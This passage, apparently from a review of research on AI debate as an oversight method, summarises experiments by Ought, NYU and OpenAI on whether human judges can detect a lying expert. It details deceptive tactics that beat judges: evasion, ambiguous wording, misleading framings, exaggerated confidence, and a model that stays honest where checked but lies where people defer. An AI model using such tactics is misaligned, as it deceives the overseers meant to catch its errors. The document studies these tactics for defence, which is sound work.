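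Voting can even make errors more likely. If 70% of judges would believe the malicious expert on one step, a single judge gets that step wrong 70% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of nine 90%. If the final verdict depends on this step, the honest answer can win at most about 10% of the time with nine judges, however reliable they are on the other steps. To prevent this, the honest expert needs a way to divide the misleading step into questions that judges answer correctly.

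### The 2020 experiment with film reviews

For its next experiment, Ought planned to have its employees devise the strategies and test them in small trees first. In January 2020, Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in which judges assessed fixed arguments instead of questioning experts.

An expert read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident either that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, called a claim tree, even when the claim was false. For each step, a second expert who had also read the review supplied at most 200 characters of quotations meant to undermine it.

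Saunders and colleagues made three versions of each tree. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, and each subclaim rested on quotations. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was given the quotations. At least four people judged each step.

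Under a weakest-link rule, the claim counted as true only if the judges considered every step valid. This rule suits the research because Saunders and colleagues cared most about not accepting false claims.

Ought built 51 trees and collected enough judgements to analyse 49, of which 24 argued for true claims and 25 for false ones. Of the 2,722 judgements in total, 1,552 were on depth-2 trees, which averaged 4.2 steps each.

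| | Depth 0: claim only | Depth 1: quotations | Depth 2: subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, recall is the share of true claims accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims classified correctly. (The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees rather than 49.)

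Without an argument (depth 0), the judges could not tell true claims from false ones. Their median estimate was 50% for both, and when forced to choose "true" or "false" they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. The arguments and rebuttals therefore seem to have helped. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is too small to show that splitting an argument into subclaims also helped.

### Thresholds fitted afterwards

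These figures look better than they should, because Saunders and colleagues chose two settings after seeing the data. One was which judgement represented a step, for example the median or one of the lowest. The other was the threshold that judgement had to exceed for the step to count as valid. For each depth, they picked the combination that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.8. Precision above 0.8 can't count as a finding, because the search required it.

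At depth 2, the chosen combination was the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight judgements per step, the 1st percentile is very close to the lowest judgement, so one sceptical judge could get a whole argument rejected. Other settings gave much worse results. Requiring the 25th-percentile judgement to exceed 50% gave a precision of 0.60, recall of 0.50 and accuracy of 0.59. Using the median with a threshold of 75% gave the same precision, but recall fell to 0.25 and accuracy to 0.55. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

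The sample is also small. The precision of 0.91 means that 10 of 11 accepted claims were true. Even if the settings had been fixed in advance, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 59% to nearly 100%. Saunders and colleagues called the analysis exploratory and the method brittle.

The individual judgements show why the settings mattered so much. Judges often gave very different estimates for the same step, and most of the average estimates were above 50%, even for claims that the experts had written as false. The judges tended to err towards belief, and a majority vote does not remove an error that most judges share. Using the lowest estimate gives every judge something close to a veto, which helps if at least one of them sees the problem.

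The drawback is that judges also reject many sound arguments. Suppose each of seven judges independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a valid step, and one objection is enough to reject it. A sound argument with four steps then survives with probability 0.9²⁸, or about 5%. The judges in the experiment did better, but at the chosen settings they still rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Under the weakest-link rule, longer arguments make this worse, because each additional step is another chance for a true claim to be rejected. Whether the judges reject a false claim depends on whether they notice the faulty step.

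### Why judges accepted false claims

Saunders and colleagues studied the mistakes in detail at the setting with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. They counted nine false claims that the judges accepted, although a precision of 0.60 implies eight. The judges' failure to notice that important evidence was missing contributed to eight of these mistakes, and overly complex steps also contributed to eight. Most of the mistakes had both causes.

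One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached audiences worldwide despite China's ban on the film. The four subclaims, simplified, were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. The judges were told to assume that all four were true, and the main claim seems to follow from them.

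The conclusion does not follow from the subclaims, because none of them covers what the reviewer was glad about. The reviewer was excited for people to see the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The judges didn't notice the gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to consist of quotations from the review, which doesn't discuss the argument.

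In hidden-text debates, the honest expert can answer a misleading quotation by quoting its context. With the film reviews, this failed in two situations. Sometimes nothing in the text directly contradicts the misleading inference. In other cases, the correction is spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters and does not fit into 200 characters. For example, one reviewer called some adult characters "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support a claim that they were high-school pupils. Various remarks showed otherwise, such as a mention that one was a college graduate, but they were hard to condense into a short quotation.

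Saunders and colleagues suggested letting the second expert write rebuttals in their own words and dividing the argument into simpler steps. They had not tried either. Simpler steps would require larger trees, and errors and work grow with the size of the tree.

The opposite mistake, rejecting a true claim, happened 12 times at the same setting. In half of these cases, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a reviewer may convey that a film is good through two paragraphs of description without ever saying so, and no short extract can convey the same opinion.

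### No live opponent

The 2019 design centres on a contest between two answers, but judges in the film-review experiment were not given competing answers and could not ask questions. The person who wrote a false claim also wrote the argument for it, which is part of the malicious expert's job, but could not respond to the rebuttals, watch which steps judges accepted, or change the argument to exploit a weakness.

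The writers were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. They chose claims that suited depth-2 trees and required only small inferences from the text. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that untrained writers might be worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones. In the notation used earlier, the experiment measured judge accuracy against a few fixed and fairly weak choices of m. A live opponent who studied the judges' mistakes could have written many more arguments like the one about the banned film. But a live honest expert could have explained what was wrong with that argument. Accuracy in a real contest might therefore have been lower or higher.

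### Why Ought stopped

In January 2020, Saunders and colleagues still hoped that trees of depth 5 would work for a larger set of claims than trees of depth 2, and that judges could eventually assess claims about whole collections of books. But when Ought later announced Elicit, a tool for making forecasts that rely on human judgement, it said that its factored evaluation experiments had run until the end of 2019. Evans (2020) had linked to the results in a post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented that he found the experiments not very conclusive. He asked whether this was the final update and what had happened, but nobody replied under the post.

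In *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020), Ought still counted factored evaluation and debate among the approaches that would probably be needed for AI to exceed human performance on hard qualitative questions, but called them "yet unproven". It also considered human work too expensive at the scale it had in mind, and AI models could not yet do the work instead. In 2019, Ought had built a system with GPT-2, an early language model, that split factual questions into subquestions and searched the web for the answers. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

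Ought gave a fuller explanation in August 2022, when someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why it was building a product instead of working on alignment directly. Ought replied that in its early experiments, choosing the right task, such as essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, had been about as hard as choosing the right mechanism or implementing it correctly. When an experiment failed, Ought could not easily tell whether the mechanism did not work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. Ought said the findings depended heavily on assumptions about the task and seemed unlikely to hold in later applications, and that a product with real users gave it a clearer idea of which tasks mattered.

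Ought gave this explanation more than two years later, while arguing for its new approach, so it may make the decision look simpler than it was. But it fits the 2020 results, which changed sharply with the settings and depended on what could be said in 200 characters. It also means that Ought's reason for abandoning the experiments was not that it had found a dishonest strategy that always wins.

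Ought carried the idea of small steps into Elicit, which became a research assistant. Ought's example was the question of whether a medical study was double-blind, meaning that neither participants nor researchers knew who received the treatment. A program can split this into questions about participants and researchers, then into whether there was a placebo, and finally into whether a particular paragraph mentions one, which a language model can answer. People can inspect each step, but no malicious expert is trying to corrupt it. Stuhlmüller still mentioned adversarial methods at times, and in one forum comment listed debate and splitting up verification among the techniques that might help stop language models from misrepresenting things.

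In September 2023, Ought (2023) turned Elicit into a separate public benefit corporation, to which it sold its intellectual property and transferred most of its staff.

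## How well human judges have done

In Ought's last experiment, judges assessed arguments that nobody could defend or revise. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers based mainly at New York University tested whether people judge better when opposing experts argue for each answer. Their first two experiments found no benefit from written arguments. A third, with trained debaters, found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Two studies from 2025 examined judges who start with their own opinion, or who know which answer an AI model prefers.

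### Written arguments in one and two turns

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). The writers read texts of about 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset, mostly science-fiction stories. Each writer received one of two answers to a question and wrote up to 500 characters in its favour, with one to three supporting quotations. For each judge who picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

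The judges were 194 online workers. They could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds, so the capability gap came from a time limit and not from a hidden text. In some rounds they saw only the story. In others they also saw both writers' quotations, or the quotations and the arguments together. The results varied with how tempting the wrong answer had been to earlier readers:

| Who had found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
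|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The quotations helped in all three groups. Adding the arguments lowered accuracy by two to five percentage points, which Parrish and colleagues treat as no clear effect. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. Ignoring the arguments protects a judge from the malicious writer, but the judge also misses whatever the honest writer had to say.

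The two arguments did not respond to each other, so neither writer could expose a flaw in the other's case. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had professional writers add a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the best 16, who now had up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges could also abstain, which paid off under one set of bonuses if they were less than 60% sure and under the other if they were less than 75% sure.

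| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, quotations only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Lower threshold, with arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Higher threshold, quotations only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Higher threshold, with arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments again made no statistically significant difference. Bad writing is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments and both sides averaged more than 7 out of 10. About nine in ten of the sampled rebuttals responded to the argument they were meant to answer. But the judges could search the story themselves, and the quotations showed them where to look, so the arguments had less to add than in a task where judges can't read the text.

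### Debate with trained debaters

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people who took turns as experts and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, and six were members of the research team. The questions again came from QuALITY, but this time the judge never saw the story. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and states how likely each is to be correct.
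2. Both experts write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and gives new probabilities, which the experts can see.
4. The experts reply in turn, and the exchange continues until the judge decides to stop.

Each statement could contain up to 750 characters, including 250 characters of verified quotations. The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped immediately scored −1 for giving the correct answer 50% and 0 for giving it 100%. The malicious expert's score rose with the probability the judge gave the wrong answer. In consultancy, the expert had twice as much space per turn. The experimenters also ran both formats with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in place of the human experts.

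| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The ten-point difference between the human formats is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The debates also started earlier, in February 2023, while the consultancies started in June, by which time some participants had changed and the rest had more practice.

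In consultancy, where one person argues without an opponent, people arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges in human consultancies scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have scored by answering 50% at the start. Judges in human debates averaged −0.89, only a little better than −1, because the scoring formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that clumsy lies revealed which side the model was on, whereas judges could never quite rule out that an honest consultant was lying.

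### Why the results differed

The NYU experiments used similar questions but differed in almost everything else:

| | One turn | Two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for five minutes per judgement | Quotations only, no time limit |
| Exchange | One argument each | An argument and a rebuttal | As many rounds as the judge wants |
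| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Experts | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly trained debaters |
| Comparison | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | Consultancy |

Michael and colleagues offer three explanations for their better result. Experts who might always face another round have more reason to avoid claims that their opponent can refute. A judge who can ask questions can clear up misunderstandings, and a judge who cannot skim the story has to pay attention to the debate. No controlled experiment has tested these explanations. The closest is a set of pilot debates in which the judge could not intervene. These debates confused both experts and judges, and often ended too early because the honest expert overestimated how convincing the argument already was.

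The experts' skill may also affect how well judges do. Judges were more accurate in debates with human experts than with GPT-4 (84% against 78%), but less accurate in consultancy (74% against 80%). Michael and colleagues take this as evidence that better experts make debate more reliable and consultancy less so. If that held for far more capable AI models, it would be a strong argument for debate. However, neither difference is statistically significant, and GPT-4 differed from the human experts in more than skill. For example, 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the human experts.

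The last row of the table matters as much as the explanations. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments add anything to quotations from both sides, and Michael and colleagues asked whether a second expert adds anything to the first. The answer to the first question can be no and the answer to the second yes without contradiction. Michael and colleagues had no group of judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, so part of the advantage of debate may come from having a second expert to quote the evidence for the other side.

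### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues' debates were about the plots of obscure science-fiction stories, and few judges began with a view: in 91% of the debates, the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already have views. They surveyed 650 Americans and recruited 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

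The judges assessed 121 factual claims that had been checked against scientific articles. A judge's general views are not enough to settle such claims. For example, someone who believes in masks may wrongly reject the claim that home-made cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The experts were copies of GPT-4o that could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges could not consult the sources. Each session had three rounds, and the judges gave their answers before and after the session.

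| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven percentage points. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. They base their claim that debate helped mainstream judges most on this comparison. The sceptics' 4.7 points could be due to chance (p = 0.2 in the main analysis, although the caption of one chart gives a much lower value).

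When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. But when judges started with the wrong answer and the consultant was right, sceptics changed their minds nearly as often as mainstream judges (72.1% compared with 77.5%). Each percentage is based on 40 to 76 sessions.

The comparison between the formats is weakened because the debate judges were more practised and more careful than the full group that judged the consultancies. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the experimenters then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 were hardly more accurate before the debates started, so they did not know much more about the subject, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

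Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so it is still unclear whether debate helps people on that subject. Carro and colleagues reported in 2026 that people corrected their judgements through debate on unfamiliar scientific topics, where judges have fewer fixed opinions.

### Judges who know what the model thinks

In these experiments, the judge gained nothing by trusting an expert blindly. But people who use AI models know that the model is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied whether these people can tell when the model is wrong.

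In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who discussed hard questions with a language model did better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that careful questioning had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on the factual questions, participants who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right than those who had exchanged one or none. A follow-up data set showed the same pattern. Much of the improvement could have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works only while people know things that the model does not, so it stops working as models improve.

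For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer unaided, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. Each of 192 participants answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, an early chat model, and answered again. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants also read an argument for each of the two answers before the conversation, much like a one-turn debate.

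The participants' scores rose from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's answer every time. Those who read both arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments.

The average combines two opposite effects. Conversation moved participants towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, though less strongly when it was wrong. For someone who began undecided, the average shift would raise confidence in the model's answer from 50% to about 82% if the answer was correct, and to about 69% if it was not. Reading both arguments weakened this shift in both cases. Participants who had read them were more accurate when the model was wrong, but this finding comes from an analysis that Recchia and colleagues had not planned.

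The model was wrong on 192 questions, one for each participant, and participants got 72 of these right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced the answer together from different replies, or both. So careful questioning sometimes worked, but in most cases participants still answered wrongly after about seven minutes of conversation.

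In a second experiment, participants received long answers written by GPT-4 and could check them online. One group also received GPT-4's advice on how to research its claims, but the advice gave no overall advantage. Researching the answers made both groups more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This is worrying for any plan that relies on people checking answers for themselves.

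### Where the mistakes came from

Michael and colleagues noted the causes of every wrong verdict in the human debates and consultancies. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies, and one mistake can have several causes.

| What went wrong | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from the malicious consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest expert left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
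| Judge overlooked a clear argument by the honest expert | 38% | 20% |
| Malicious expert played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge gave in to rhetoric or style | 8% | 8% |

These cases and the other studies suggest four main causes of error: missing evidence, trust in fluent claims, prior belief and deference. A malicious expert can exploit all four to some extent, but has more control over some than others.

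Missing evidence is the most common cause in the table. A consultant alone decides what the judge sees. Participants in Michael and colleagues' study realized that a malicious consultant, when asked for evidence on the other side, could reply that the story contained none. An opponent can prevent this only if they find the evidence and the judge notices it. The malicious expert cannot make the honest expert careless, but if it is free to choose which wrong answer to defend, it can pick one whose refutation is hard to find or scattered across the text.

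Trust in fluent or detailed claims is easier to exploit. In the one-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues found that ten extra words made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer, and an extra quotation added 4.2 points. Several judges in the two-turn experiment said they had chosen the more detailed answer. Anyone can add words and quotations for either answer. Experimenters can limit a text's length, but they can't easily limit how authoritative it sounds.

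The malicious expert can look for a wrong answer that fits the judge's prior beliefs, although it cannot create those beliefs. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the experts could even see which arguments were working from the judge's changing probabilities. Even a correct prior belief gives a judge little protection, as with the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study when a consultant contradicted them.

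Deference when unsure is different because the expert earns it over many questions. The models in Recchia and colleagues' experiments made their mistakes by accident. A malicious model could build a reputation by answering honestly wherever people can check, then lie on questions where it expects them to defer. Debate makes simple deference harder, since the judge cannot defer to two experts who disagree. But that advantage shrinks if the judge knows which answer the model would give when nobody tells it what to defend.

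Other mistakes are the judge's own and are easy to prevent. In a third of the wrongly decided debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could answer the last argument. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in such cases. Without this rule, a malicious expert can gain an advantage by saving a false claim until the judge seems ready to stop.

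### What an accuracy of 84% means

At 84% accuracy, the judges got about one question in six wrong. Three of their 24 mistakes in debates weren't their fault, because they involved a faulty question or answer. Without those three debates, the judges would still have been wrong about one time in seven. Michael and colleagues estimate that even perfect judging would have scored only about 92.5%. With 154 debates, chance alone could also have moved the result by five or six points in either direction.

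Training on verdicts that are 84% accurate would favour honesty over the strategies that these malicious experts used, but 84% is below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted. Ten independent verdicts at this accuracy would all be right about 17% of the time.

A judge's confidence is not a reliable guide to which verdicts are safe to trust. When judges in human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. Better judges may help. The two best made no mistakes in 36 debates between them, and everyone in the better half of the group was right at least 90% of the time. But Michael and colleagues identified these judges by their results, so some of the best will have been lucky. Two judges with an 8% error rate would get through 36 debates between them without a mistake about one time in twenty.

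The figure also depends on who argued for the wrong answer. In Khan and colleagues' later experiments, human judges reached 88% accuracy against AI experts. Michael and colleagues' malicious experts were mostly students with at least a year of competitive debating, who had to defend whichever wrong answer they were given. An AI model that answers thousands of questions could instead tell the truth on most and lie only where it expects to succeed. Its success rate on those questions could be far higher than one in six, even if the judge's average accuracy stayed the same. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies, and that reading the transcripts is a poor way to find them, because the reader would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

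## Why testing cannot cover every malicious strategy

One dishonest strategy that keeps winning whatever the honest expert tries would refute the claim, but honest wins support it only for the strategies that the malicious experts actually used. In a made-up case, the malicious expert has three ways of arguing:

| Malicious strategy | Judge picks the honest answer | Malicious expert wins |
|---|---|---|
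| A | 95% | 5% |
| B | 90% | 10% |
| C | 40% | 60% |

If nobody thinks of C, and the players use A and B equally often, the judge's measured accuracy is 92.5%, which is above the 90% that Barnes and colleagues aimed for. But the worst-case accuracy, against an opponent who uses C, is 40%, which is worse than chance.

The judge's average accuracy can stay high even after someone has found C. If one player in twenty uses C and the rest use A and B, it is still about 90%. Experimenters therefore need to check each malicious player's results separately and ask others to copy anyone who wins unusually often. The average is also a poor predictor of what happens in training. If a developer rewards an AI model for winning, C earns the most reward, so a model that discovers C will probably use it in every debate, which would lower the judge's accuracy to 40%.

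### Why more debates do not help

Running more debates reduces one kind of uncertainty, about how often a particular malicious expert wins. Suppose the expert plays 100 debates and loses them all. If its true chance of winning each one is q, the probability of losing all 100 is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5% when q is about 0.03, so the experimenter can say with 95% confidence that the expert wins less than about 3% of the time. After 1,000 debates without a dishonest win, the upper limit would be about 0.3%.

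These limits apply only to one opponent who keeps playing the same way on the same kind of question. If a player never thinks of C, the experimenter would know nothing about how the judge responds to C, even after that player lost a million debates.

This second kind of uncertainty depends on how likely the players were to find a winning strategy if one existed. Suppose an experimenter initially sees an even chance that such a strategy exists. If the players would have found it 80% of the time, their failure lowers that chance to 17%. If they would have found it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 44%. Extra debates help only if the players use them to try new ideas, and nobody can measure how likely people are to think of something they have not thought of.

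### When the honest expert plays badly

A dishonest expert's win does not refute the claim if a better honest expert could have prevented it. In nearly half of the wrongly decided debates that Michael and colleagues examined, the honest expert had left out important evidence.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes an informal debate at OpenAI in which experts in theoretical computer science argued over whether two classes of computational problem, PP and BPP, are probably the same. A layperson who hardly interacted with the experts picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert could easily have corrected the mistake but didn't know about it. In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain logic problem, a judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and several others who later read the transcript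 all identified the liar. Two debates on different questions prove little, but the liar's win in the first clearly owed more to the format than to skill.

Sometimes the problem is the question. While constructing dishonest arguments, Barnes and colleagues realised that several promising questions were underspecified and that a different answer was quite reasonable. They also had trouble with a question about the strange behaviour of slinkies, because videos showed what happens but neither the experts nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. An honest expert who can only report an observation has no argument for the judge to check, so a loss on such a question is not evidence against debate.

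An experiment is informative only if both experts play close to their best. Irving and Askell point out that with debaters picked at random, honesty might win only because nobody had practised lying. They suggest letting debaters practise against each other and keeping those who win more often. But they acknowledge that there might still be a better dishonest strategy that nobody has found, and the same is true of honest strategies.

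### OpenAI's human debates

In its debates of 2019 and 2020, OpenAI deliberately searched for dishonest strategies that could win. Barnes and colleagues describe a loop in which they ran debates and checked whether honesty won reliably. If it did, they planned to try harder to find flaws in the rules, with more debates, harder questions or a bounty. If it did not, they identified the problem, designed a new rule to deal with it, and started again.

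Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One is whether the water level in a glass rises, falls or stays the same when an ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts in the water. The team had also tried hidden-text tasks, but preferred physics because the judge has to follow unfamiliar concepts. They wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that the experts reliably got right, and that no single argument settled.

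At first, the experts took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and online workers judged the transcripts. Barnes and colleagues then switched to better judges who could talk to the experts. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably pick the honest answer. The team stopped comparing formats statistically and looked for rules that would let judges reach the 90% target within ten minutes. They also wanted everyone taking part to feel that the rules put dishonesty at a fundamental disadvantage.

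### Evasion and misleading frameworks

The malicious expert's most obvious tactic in free-text debates was to avoid the question. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest expert asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. To avoid answering, the malicious expert pretended not to understand "varying" and asked a question of their own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections each side had answered. The honest expert is supposed to lead the debate to the flaw in the opponent's argument, but here the malicious expert could keep changing the subject.

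Barnes and colleagues responded with a fixed structure:

1. Each expert supports their position with two to four short claims, in no more than 250 characters altogether.
2. Each expert objects to parts of the other's argument.
3. The expert whose argument is under attack accepts or disputes each objection.
4. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no disputed objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round, and that decides the whole debate.

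This made it harder to change the subject, because the next round is about a single objection and nothing else.

A subtler tactic was to divide the problem up in the wrong way and then make only true statements within that framework. Honest experts seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking the framework than when they presented their own case. Under the new rules, both experts therefore presented their arguments at the same time, and each could attack the other's.

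True statements can suggest a false conclusion, and an expert who may only dispute individual statements then has nothing to object to. To address this, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a further rule that adds to every round the question of which answer is better given everything the experts have said in that round. The honest expert could make this question the subject of the next round and explain why the conclusion does not follow. Ought's judges had accepted the false claim about the banned film because true statements suggested it, and Ought's format gave the honest expert no way to object that it did not follow.

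### Ambiguity and cross-examination

The fixed structure made another tactic more effective. Experts had to refer to difficult concepts in very few words, and the judge saw one small piece of the argument at a time. A malicious expert could therefore use a phrase with two meanings and choose between them later, depending on which part of the argument came under attack.

In one debate, the malicious expert argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. This argument switches between two meanings of "the iceberg": the ice together with the air inside it, and only the ice that remains. The displacement of the remaining ice does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. The water would spill over if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The honest expert could try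 to explain the switch, but this did not work reliably in the space available.

Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to stop an opponent from making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning is convenient. An expert may question a copy of the opponent as it was when it wrote the statement. The copy does not know what has happened in the debate since, so it cannot fit its answer to the later arguments. The expert can then show the judge the question and the answer.

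For example, suppose the malicious expert claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The expert reaches five by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The honest expert asks the copy whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the second count is correct, but the total includes 5 twice. If it does not, the second count is wrong, because only 7 remains. Either way, the honest expert knows which part of the argument to attack. If different copies give different answers, the honest expert can show the judge the contradiction.

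If the rule works as intended, it defeats every strategy that relies on changing a statement's meaning afterwards, including versions nobody has tried. But the argument for the rule depends on the honest expert being able to predict what the copy will say. Barnes and colleagues expected this to be possible for two copies of one AI model that share their internal processing. They also thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

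Since nobody can copy a person, the human players had to imitate the rule. If an opponent gave an unexpected answer under cross-examination, the players went back to the earlier round, had the opponent commit to that answer, and replayed the debate from there. A losing player could have kept going back to prevent the debate from ending, so the players had to agree to act in good faith. Barnes and colleagues considered this acceptable because the problem came from using people and would not arise with AI models. But it meant the human debates could not test how the rule holds up against a player who abuses it in every possible way.

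### Endless debates and exaggerated certainty

Some tactics arose from the rules themselves. At one stage, the experimenters chose at random which expert could pick the subject of the next round. A malicious expert could then raise the same question whenever they were chosen, and the debate might never reach anything simple enough for the judge to decide. Barnes and Christiano therefore made the experts give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. An honest expert who knows where the flaw is gains more than they gave up, because exposing the flaw wins the debate. A malicious expert who keeps steering the debate towards correct statements loses points each time and gains nothing.

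Another problem was that a malicious expert could win by exaggerating probabilities. Suppose the evidence justifies 98% confidence in a statement. The honest expert says 98%, and the malicious expert says 99.99%. If the expert whose figure looks more accurate afterwards wins, the malicious expert wins whenever the statement turns out to be true, which happens 98% of the time.

The solution was to score the experts by how much probability they gave to what turned out to be the case, using a rule under which the honest figure has the best average score. With the natural logarithm of that probability as the score, the honest expert averages

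0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ −0.10,

and the malicious expert averages

0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001 ≈ −0.18.

The malicious expert still scores slightly better most of the time, but far worse in the rare cases when the statement is false. This works only if training rewards the average score rather than the number of wins.

Each of these changes removed a known tactic, but it also changed the game, so earlier honest wins counted for less and the search for dishonest strategies had to start again. The fixed structure stopped evasion but made ambiguity more useful to the malicious expert. Letting a randomly chosen expert pick the next subject made endless debates possible. The search ended with the obfuscated argument, which Barnes and Christiano could not fix. The honest expert knows that such an argument has a flaw but cannot find it.

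In a later interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done. The host, Daniel Filan, asked how anyone could become confident that rules people had failed to break would also hold for powerful AI systems. Barnes did not think anyone could provide strong assurance of this. She hoped to give principled arguments for why a rule excludes whole classes of strategies, which would be somewhat better than reporting that people had tried and failed to break it. Cross-examination is the best example from her own work.

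### The call for outside adversaries

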